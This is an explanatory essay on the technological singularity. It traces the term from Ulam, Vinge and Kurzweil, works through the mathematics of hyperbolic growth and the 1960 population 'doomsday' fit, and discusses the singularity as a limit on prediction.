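# The singularity: whether the concept is coherent, and what it means for a civilisation

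## Where the word comes from and what it borrows

The technological singularity, usually just "the singularity", is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology. Writers who use the term agree on little beyond that. Some mean runaway growth, while others mean a date past which nobody can foresee anything, the arrival of machines that improve themselves, or a change in the way whole societies run. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* combines several of these meanings. It defines the singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which artificial general intelligence (a machine with the all-round abilities of a person) outpaces human intelligence. Innovation can transform society without thinking machines, as steam power and factories did in the nineteenth century.

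The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it already had more than one meaning, and writers on the future have drawn on all of them.

### Formulas that fail at a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. A simple example of growth over time is 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed later date. As t approaches T, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the result grows without limit. At t = T the function has no value, because dividing by zero is undefined.

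The CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* defines exponential growth, by contrast, as growth in which the increase is proportional to the size already reached, and gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The balance doubles about every seventy years. At a higher interest rate it would grow faster, but it would still be finite on any given day.

The table compares two quantities that both start at 1. One follows the formula 100/(100 − t), with t in years, and the other doubles every ten years.

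| Years elapsed | 100/(100 − t) | Doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 32 |
| 90 | 10 | 512 |
| 99 | 100 | 955 |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 1,017 |
| 100 | no value | 1,024 |
| 110 | −10 | 2,048 |

The exponential quantity is the larger of the two until about five weeks before the end of the century. A singularity depends on how long each doubling takes, not on great size or a steep curve. The exponential quantity always doubles in ten years, while the other takes fifty years to double the first time, then twenty-five, then twelve and a half, and so on. These periods add up to one hundred years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. The second quantity's percentage growth rate rises along with its size, from 1% a year at the start to 100% a year at year 99. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the formula gives infinity is a finite-time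 singularity.

No population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing it some time before T. After T the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population. In this sense, a finite-time singularity is a property of the formula. It puts a limit on how long the formula can hold, but does not show what the population or economy will do instead.

### Two ideas from black holes

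Physicists use "singularity" to mean a breakdown in space and time. The best-known case lies inside a black hole, a region from which not even light can escape. Lumen Learning's astronomy textbook chapter *Black Holes* describes the usual picture of a collapsed star whose matter has reached infinite density and zero volume. It calls this a major challenge to our understanding of matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports that specialists disagree widely over how to define a singularity. The most widely accepted approach starts from paths through space and time that cannot continue. An observer on such a path would, after a finite time, "run out of world". This makes it awkward to call the singularity a thing with a location, because locations require a well-behaved geometry and the geometry has failed. Many physicists conclude that general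 relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down there and needs a replacement. This closely resembles the case of 1/(T − t), because in both cases the mathematics stops giving answers and what really happens remains open.

The event horizon is the boundary of the black hole and is distinct from the singularity. Nobody outside can see past it, and nothing that has crossed it can come back. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and the equations of general relativity hold on both sides of it. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual at the moment of crossing. A singularity does not by itself guarantee a horizon. Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, some paths of light are incomplete, but physicists need further assumptions to infer a horizon.

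The two ideas make different claims when applied to history. A singularity would be a time when our theories of economies and societies stop giving sensible answers. A horizon would be a time that people today cannot see beyond, or one from which there is no way back, and either could be true without the other. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, uses the second meaning in his sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He takes the horizon in talk about AI to be the point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself without human help. Other writers use the word for the limit of foresight. Time runs only one way, so "no return" adds something only if it means that nobody could any longer stop or reverse the process.

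### From Adams to Ulam

People wrote about runaway technology before anyone called it a singularity. One of them was the American historian Henry Adams, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured progress by the world's coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving the figure every ten years, he got 234 for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no statistics for earlier centuries, so he guessed, remarking that "theory may assume what it likes" until the authorities agreed. He also tried a rule in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the one before.

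Neither rule reaches infinity at any date, because doubling or squaring a finite number gives another finite number. Adams later wrote as though one did. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) studies how people predict long-term technological change. It quotes a 1909 text in which he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1904 he worried more about people than about machines. He thought the human mind had so far reacted successfully to each new force, but that another generation of the same acceleration "would require a new social mind".

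The word came from Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician and a friend of John von Neumann for twenty-five years. After von Neumann, who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam for a memorial article. Ulam told J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that December that the draft was "written in haste". The published article, *John von Neumann* (1958), has one sentence on the subject. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which seem to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

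Ulam was paraphrasing an undated conversation from memory, and it is unclear whether von Neumann used the word himself or Ulam supplied it. The sentence links technology with the way people live, and says that human affairs would come to an end. It doesn't give a date for the singularity or mention a growth formula or an intelligent machine. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's fear that "our present civilization" might stop valuing abstract science and that quite different things might come to occupy people's minds. So the word was ambiguous from the start between a singularity in technology and a singularity in civilisation. Ulam may have seen no need to choose, since he described the two as happening together.

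"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and both men would have known it. The formula 1/(T − t) goes to infinity as t nears T. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and however close one gets to the point, it still takes values arbitrarily close to any number. It is unclear from the article whether Ulam meant this or simply "fundamental". On the following page, though, he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they first knew it. No such extension can run straight through a singularity. Ulam doesn't link the two passages, but if he had the mathematics in mind, the image fits a failure of forecasting better than it fits a quantity going to infinity.

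Later quotations have narrowed the sentence by leaving words out. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil quotes it with an ellipsis in place of the words about changes in human life, then says that von Neumann had observed exponential progress. Ulam wrote "accelerating", which need not mean exponential. Fisher and Severini, who cite Ulam's article, print the same shortened version. Readers who know only that version will think von Neumann was talking about technology, with the end of human affairs as its consequence.

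### Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea that machines would take over invention has a separate origin. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that such a machine could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", not a singularity.

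Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected the word with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he first used the term on a panel in 1982. He put it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison conflates the singularity, which is the knotted space-time at the centre, with the horizon, which keeps an outside observer from seeing in. Vinge's practical concern was with seeing ahead, and he complained that the singularity made it impossible for science fiction writers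 to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard statement at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecasts entities of greater than human intelligence and says he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. They might be computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, or people made superhumanly intelligent by computer interfaces or biology. The singularity is the point at which our old models no longer work because of these entities.

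Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in full and disagrees with it. He writes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. A society that technology had changed beyond recognition, but in which humans were still the most intelligent beings, might well have had a singularity on Ulam's wording but not on Vinge's definition. Other writers had already dropped the requirement of superhuman intelligence. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, which the dictionary also quotes, a character credits the idea to Vinge but explains it in a way that requires no superhuman mind, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

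Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the word famous. He defines the singularity as a future period, not a point, in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". His book *The Singularity Is Near* puts it at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation and finds that the date comes largely from extrapolating computer hardware, together with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. That guess is a judgement about society and cannot be derived from hardware trends.

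The same chapter explains the word with a graph of 1/x and a description of a black hole, but Kurzweil then withdraws most of the comparison. He writes that growth rates will stay finite and that there will be no mathematical rupture, although it will seem like one to people who have not merged with their technology. His figures are consistent with finite growth. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which by his reckoning gives the twenty-first century about twenty thousand years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000, an enormous but finite amount. He also claims that for some technologies the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, but even that kind of curve has a finite value on every date.

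Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in his online book *The Technium* that a chart of exponential growth contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) concedes this. He replies that the metaphor was always to the event horizon, which is hard to see past, rather than to a point of infinity. He then weakens the metaphor by saying that people can still use their intelligence to work out a good deal about life beyond the horizon. He also agrees that the singularity is not a discrete event.

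Kurzweil keeps the claim that a smooth curve can reach a level at which it transforms the world. His example is the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew. When it doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same run of doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, and the effects were far greater although the curve had the same shape. This is a fair reply to Kelly, but if the curve looks the same everywhere, we can't use it to locate the singularity. We can only do that by looking at the effects on people and their institutions, so Kurzweil has to return to the part of Ulam's sentence that he left out.

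This history raises two questions. Does the word refer to one well-defined claim, or have Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil each used it for a different one? And does it still mean anything when applied to a civilisation, which has no single quantity that could become infinite and no agreed equations that could break down?

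## The singularity as runaway growth

Some writers use "the singularity" to mean a pattern of growth, the meaning that mathematics can state most exactly. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* finds three parts in any such claim: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Anyone can check the first two parts against data, but the third needs a further argument, because a steep curve does not show what happens to a society.

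### The growth equation

Many models of growth come down to one equation:

dx/dt = g·x^φ

Here x is whatever grows, such as population, output or knowledge, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant g scales that gain, and the feedback exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the gain depends on the current size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). As x grows, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays the same if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

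To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side and integrate. If x starts at 1, the answer for any φ other than 1 is

x = [1 + (1 − φ)·g·t]^(1/(1−φ))

and for φ = 1 it is x = e^(g·t). Suppose that g is 0.02, so that growth starts at 2% a year in every case.

With φ = ½, x takes 41 years to double, then 59, then 83. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer. With φ = 1, x doubles about every 35 years forever. With φ = 2, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches 2 at year 25, 4 at year 37.5 and 8 at year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinity at year 50.

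Every exponent above 1 leads to infinity at some finite date, which for these starting values is 1/((φ − 1)·g) years away. The date depends heavily on how far the exponent is above 1. An exponent of 1.1 puts it 500 years away, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 5,000 years away.

Growth can stay exponential for ever only if φ is exactly 1. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists call this a "knife-edge" solution, because the slightest change in φ destroys it. If several processes together determine how fast something grows, nothing obvious makes their combined exponent exactly 1, which is a reason to take exponents above 1 seriously.

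### Why more people might mean faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known reason for an exponent above 1. He starts from the premise that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of farmers can use the same plough design without wearing it out. A large population has more people who might think of a better plough, and everyone benefits when one of them does.

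Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* sets out the equations of Kremer's model. Output depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, L, through (A·L)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Because the exponent is less than 1, doubling the population less than doubles output. Kremer also makes the Malthusian assumption that income per person always returns to subsistence. When a new technique raises income, the population grows until the gain per person has gone. The level of technology therefore determines how large a population can survive.

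The last equation covers invention. The percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population: dA/dt = B·L·A, where B is a constant. Population grows in step with technology, and technology grows faster when there are more people. Combining the equations gives

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]·L²

which is the growth equation with φ = 2. Nobody in the model needs to become cleverer or work harder.

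The model predicts that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer found that this held over most of history. The economist Brad DeLong gives some of the figures in a paper on the Equitable Growth site: 170 million people in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 1.8 billion in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950. Population grew by about 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000, and by about 0.7% a year between 1900 and 1950. In the later period, the population was roughly ten times as large and its growth rate was roughly fifteen times as high.

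The oldest data are weak. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) points out that three of Kremer's estimates, for 25,000, 300,000 and one million years BC, come from a source that was never peer reviewed and cites no other sources. Hanson describes the same history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. Kremer's second line of evidence depends less on fitting one curve. Among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The model predicts this pattern, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment because larger populations usually also had larger and more varied territories.

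The argument does not require population growth. Sandberg also describes a version in which research uses capital as well as people. Research output rises with capital to the power β and with existing technology to the power θ, and the economy can reach a finite-time singularity with a fixed population if β + θ is more than 1. Values of 0.6 for each would be enough, although neither would produce runaway growth alone.

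### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" also describes growth that feeds on itself, but it leads to a different curve. In a short version for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he argues that evolution, including the evolution of technology, builds on its own increasing order, so order increases exponentially. As a result, the speed and cost-effectiveness of the process also increase exponentially. In Sandberg's summary, people also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this second feedback makes the growth rate itself rise. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another takes over.

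The first feedback alone gives φ = 1. Including the second changes the constant growth rate g to g·e^(ct), which rises over time. x then grows as a double exponential, meaning e raised to a power that itself grows exponentially. If g and c are both 0.02 and x starts at 1, it reaches about 6 at year 50, 600 at year 100 and 190 million at year 150. Ord gets the same kind of curve from the equation dx/dt = x·log x, and uses it to show that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

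Kurzweil's equations therefore contain no singular point, as he conceded to Kevin Kelly, though some of his figures appear to imply one. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess recounts Kurzweil's claim that the achievements of the whole twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the next steps would take fourteen years, then seven, "and so on". If each step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into 28 years, and the end of that period would be a singular date. But on Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to his fourteen and seven, but the later ones shrink too slowly, so their total grows without limit.

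Shrinking gaps between inventions produce a singularity at a finite date only if they shrink fast enough. If the first invention takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the gaps shrink towards zero but the total time grows without limit. Singularity Weblog's *A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity* wrongly argues that if the time between inventions keeps getting smaller, the total time for all possible inventions must be finite.

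Kurzweil's chart of major events in the history of life and technology is a harder case. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line and found that it pointed to the present day. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and found a singularity in 1800. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", because a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear.

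Both men discuss the chart as a picture of exponential growth, but a line on it that rises one-for-one is hyperbolic. The gap between events is always the same fraction of the time left before the chart's zero date, so infinitely many events would fit in before that date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives hyperbolic fits for two published lists of this kind, which run from cosmic and biological events to human ones such as the emergence of democracy. The fitted formulas go to infinity in 2029 and 2027. A good reason to forbid the extension, though not the one Kurzweil gives, is that people choose the events on such lists and know far more about recent centuries than about remote ones. That would bunch the events near the present whenever someone drew up the list.

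### Doomsday in 2026

The most famous test of hyperbolic growth used world population, which takes less judgement to count than milestones. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* by observing that fruit flies in milk bottles multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for resources. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. They suggested that such a population is more like a single player in a game against nature, and that it might become a stronger player as it grows.

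They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The formula gives infinity when t is 2026.87, which they dated to Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The formula's typical error over nearly two thousand years was about 7%. In the growth equation, their φ is 1 + 1/0.990, or about 2.01. Kremer's model, published 33 years later, has an exponent of exactly 2.

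They also claimed that the date was stable. Charlemagne would have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. This didn't trouble the researchers, because they didn't expect their assumption about communication to hold in the remote past.

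It is hard to judge how seriously they meant it. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported "earnest and scholarly equations", while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears about overpopulation. The paper's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Yet it treats this outcome as avoidable, and ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family.

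The formula predicted population well for decades. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population began to lag behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still slightly above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The two accounts are consistent, because the real and predicted figures crossed at about that time.

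*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the world population passed each billion. The table compares these dates with the 1960 formula. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

| Year | People (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth | Formula's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | | |
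| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The population's growth rate stopped rising at least twenty years before the formula's totals went wrong. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew faster than the formula predicted and moved ahead of it. After that the growth rate fell while the population kept rising, the opposite of what any exponent above 1 implies. Because of its earlier lead, the population did not fall behind the formula until about 1993. Johansen and Sornette date the peak growth rate to 1970, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited by UA.News, puts it in the early 1960s.

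At the start of 2026 the formula gave about 200 billion people, but the real number was a little over 8 billion. November 13 passed uneventfully. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut proposed in the paper. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations currently projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

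Kremer's model failed in its assumption about subsistence. People used better technology to become richer instead of having more children, which broke the link between ideas and population growth. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) gives this account. The formula described a real feedback but had no term for prosperity weakening it.

The physicists Johansen and Sornette kept the idea of a singularity even though they had seen the growth rate turn down. They fitted hyperbolic curves to population, world output and stock market indices, and argued that all three pointed to a change in 2052, give or take ten years. Their simplest fits gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for American share prices. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. These oscillations may describe something real, but they also make a curve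 flexible enough to fit noise. Johansen and Sornette accept that the data fix the date poorly, and that several quite different dates fit the population data about equally well.

They explain the 1970 peak as a rounding-off. Real systems are finite and have friction, so they begin to bend away from the ideal curve before the singular date, and they suggest humanity may already have entered this transition. The peak came about eighty years early, which sounds like a small error as 4% of the two thousand years they studied, but is longer than most people live. If a slowdown eighty years before the predicted date counts as a sign of the coming singularity, the theory is very hard to refute.

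### Infinity as a sign that the model has failed

The objection that nothing real can become infinite is correct, but it applies to few accounts of the singularity. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the term's meanings and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that a collapsing universe could process an infinite amount of information before it ended.

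The objection also applies to exponential growth, which people routinely accept in forecasts of savings and economies. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. If long-run impossibility disqualified a model, economists would also have to give up models of steady exponential growth.

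Sandberg discusses one attempt to rule out exponents above 1 in this way, a paper in which a model of knowledge counts as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Exponents above 1 fail the first condition and those below 1 fail the second, which leaves only φ = 1. Sandberg replies that no one should expect such a simple model to hold for all time. A formula can fit the present and the near future well and stop applying later.

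On this view, the infinity is useful because it shows where the formula must break down. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of regime, as when a substance freezes or melts. *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog post with a similar view, argued that falling fertility already made a regime change look inevitable long before 2026.

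A second reason to expect the breakdown is that the growth equation treats feedback as continuous, whereas each round of real feedback takes time. Ord shows that if rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before a given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Growth can become infinite by that date only if the rounds shrink quickly towards zero. Bellina and colleagues make the same point about their own models, which diverge in continuous time but stay finite when they run in steps. For population, the length of a round depends on how long children take to grow up. The 1960 formula had the population of 2020 doubling in about three and a half years, which is much less time than that.

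A worked example shows what the breakdown might look like. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford once wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make every singularity non-singular. By this he meant that nothing works perfectly and something always gets in the way. Take the earlier example with φ = 2 and subtract a term that is tiny at first but grows faster than the feedback:

dx/dt = 0.02x² − 0.0002x³

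The two terms cancel when x is 100, so growth stops there.

| Year | Without resistance | With resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 49 | 50 | 19 |
| 50 | no value | 28 |
| 52 | no meaning | 70 |
| 55 | no meaning | 100 |

For forty years the curves are so close that ordinary errors in the data would hide the difference. Then the second curve rises from 8 to almost 100 in a decade and levels off. The best case for the reply is that someone who fitted the first formula at year 40 would have correctly predicted a drastic change around year 50, despite wrongly predicting that the curve would reach infinity.

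A noticeable transition near year 50 depends on the high ceiling. If the resistive term is 0.005x³, growth stops at 4 instead of 100. The feedback has the same exponent, and without resistance the singular date is still year 50. But the growth rate now starts at 1.5% a year and never exceeds 2%, and x does not reach 3 until about year 61. No one living through this would notice a transition at year 50. World population resembles this case more than the first. Its growth rate peaked at about 2% and has been falling for half a century, and the population is likely to take most of another half-century to level off.

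Benford's "every" can also be challenged. Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, asked why the obstacles should be permanent and suggested that a superintelligence might find ways round them. In the example, this would raise the ceiling, making the transition steeper and bringing it closer to the singular date. Growth would become infinite again only if every limit disappeared.

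In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov gives another reason to keep infinity in the definition. Definitions that mention human-level intelligence invite arguments about how to measure it. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every level, so it does not matter which level people choose. This works inside the formula, but Kendiukhov agrees that real systems have limits. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the formula without resistance passes 150 just before year 50, but the real quantity never does. With limits, people again have to decide which level counts.

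Calling a change a "singularity" rather than a "rapid transition" adds the claim that its cause is feedback strong enough to make the percentage growth rate rise with size. It also adds a latest date for the end of this growth pattern, but leaves open how suddenly the pattern ends and what follows. Sandberg describes a model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. Growth in the model starts out hyperbolic but never reaches infinity, and the early curve doesn't show which of two outcomes will follow. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If they last, growth continues in a different form.

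### Choosing what to measure

Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology, raised a different objection in 1998. He thought that people pay most attention to whichever measure is about to peak, because it is the strongest trend at the time. They began with population, which followed a hyperbolic curve for a while. When that slowed down, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then the memory and speed of computers. Each time, all of history seemed to have been leading up to an explosion in the latest measure, and everyone forgot that they had been just as excited about the previous one. He compared such projections to working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

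This is an argument about selection. Some of the many things people can measure will always be in their fastest phase, so a search for explosive curves will succeed in any decade. A steep curve is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the argument doesn't show that every such curve flattens out. Anyone who relies on one should have a reason for choosing that quantity before seeing how it behaves, as Kremer had for population.

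The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg summarises, accepts that population growth departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s. He interprets this as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each of them, after which technology matters more than population size and the acceleration continues. He may be right, but switching the measure from population to technology makes the claim harder to test, because technology, unlike population, has no agreed unit. To make it testable, Heylighen would have to say how to measure technology and what result would show that it had stopped accelerating.

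The choice of chart can mislead as much as the choice of quantity. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat and then seems to turn sharply upwards near the right-hand edge. Kelly reproduces a set of charts by Philip Winston that extend one such curve to later and later dates. Each time the chart gets longer, the part that looked vertical sinks into the flat section and a new bend appears near the edge. The bend comes from the scale of the chart, so a person in any year would see it in their own time.

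Plotting a quantity's percentage growth rate against its size shows whether its growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The rate stays constant in exponential growth and rises with size in hyperbolic growth. By this test, world population growth looked hyperbolic for centuries, but stopped looking that way within about fifteen years of von Foerster's paper.

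## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge defines the singularity as a limit on prediction, so his version doesn't need a growth formula that reaches infinity at a calculable date. He holds that once minds greater than ours act in the world, our models of it will fail, as a goldfish's model of human affairs would. A model here can be anything people forecast with, from an economist's equations to a novelist's sense of what a character would do next. The moment when the models fail is a prediction horizon, beyond which people today can foresee little or nothing. Vinge's critics mostly agree that we can foresee little beyond it, but think we can foresee something.

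### An opaque wall

Vinge first met the problem as a writer. After publishing the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, he wanted to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described this in a 1987 collection of his stories, which the article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes. He decided that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own faces this difficulty. He wrote that once such intelligences exist, extrapolation will stop working, people will need "new models", and humans will no longer be able to understand the world.

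The claim that the world after the singularity will be beyond human understanding is much stronger than the claim that it will require new models, which someone might be able to find. Vinge's 1993 essay leans towards the stronger claim. It repeats his 1983 complaint on behalf of science fiction writers, who he says had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He went further in an interview with Kevin Kelly, saying he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University dates the interview to 1995, and Kelly's website carries it as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010).

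Vinge supports this mainly by comparing humans with animals. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he says a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In the 1993 essay he calls a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to one human insight. Strongly superhuman minds would differ from ours in kind. He expects them to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thinks our ideas of good and evil rest on the assumption that minds are isolated and exchange little information. Much of economics rests on the same assumption, so a forecaster would lack the right concepts as well as the right numbers.

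### Predicting moves and predicting results

Another argument for this limit on prediction comes from chess. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, states the strong form of Vinge's view as the claim that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

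Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that if you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as it does by making the move you predicted in each position. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its moves. This includes its programmers, unless they use a machine to help them.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that some moves will be unpredictable. A beginner can often see that a strong player is about to recapture a queen. The argument also does not apply to very simple games. Most adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman player could not surprise them with a better move. And unpredictable moves imply an unpredictable future only if people cannot foresee a result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it.

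You can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. Similarly, if you could guess each of Kasparov's chess moves correctly half the time, your chance of foreseeing all forty of his moves in a game would be about one in a trillion. Yet you could be almost certain that he would beat you. This is a real prediction, because a draw or a loss for Kasparov would refute it.

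*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. In each position, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to do far better over a whole game. If RandomBlue makes a move you rated as poor, you attribute it to chance and expect to win sooner, whereas if Deep Blue makes the same move, you suspect that you missed something. As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more confident that it will win.

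We know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, which we don't know about RandomBlue. The rules of chess make the goal obvious, but history has no such rules, and the minds in it may have goals we don't know. There may also be several superhuman minds with different goals, and if they are equally capable, nobody can confidently predict which will prevail. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. We may not be able to rule out actions outside the domain we expect when a mind acts in the wider world.

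We can make some predictions even without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge, well-designed alien machine. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could infer that they were there to carry power efficiently, whatever the aliens wanted the power for. The chess argument therefore supports only the claim that we couldn't predict the details. How far we could foresee results depends on what we can find out about the goals of superhuman minds, their number, and the limits they face.

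### The replies of 1998

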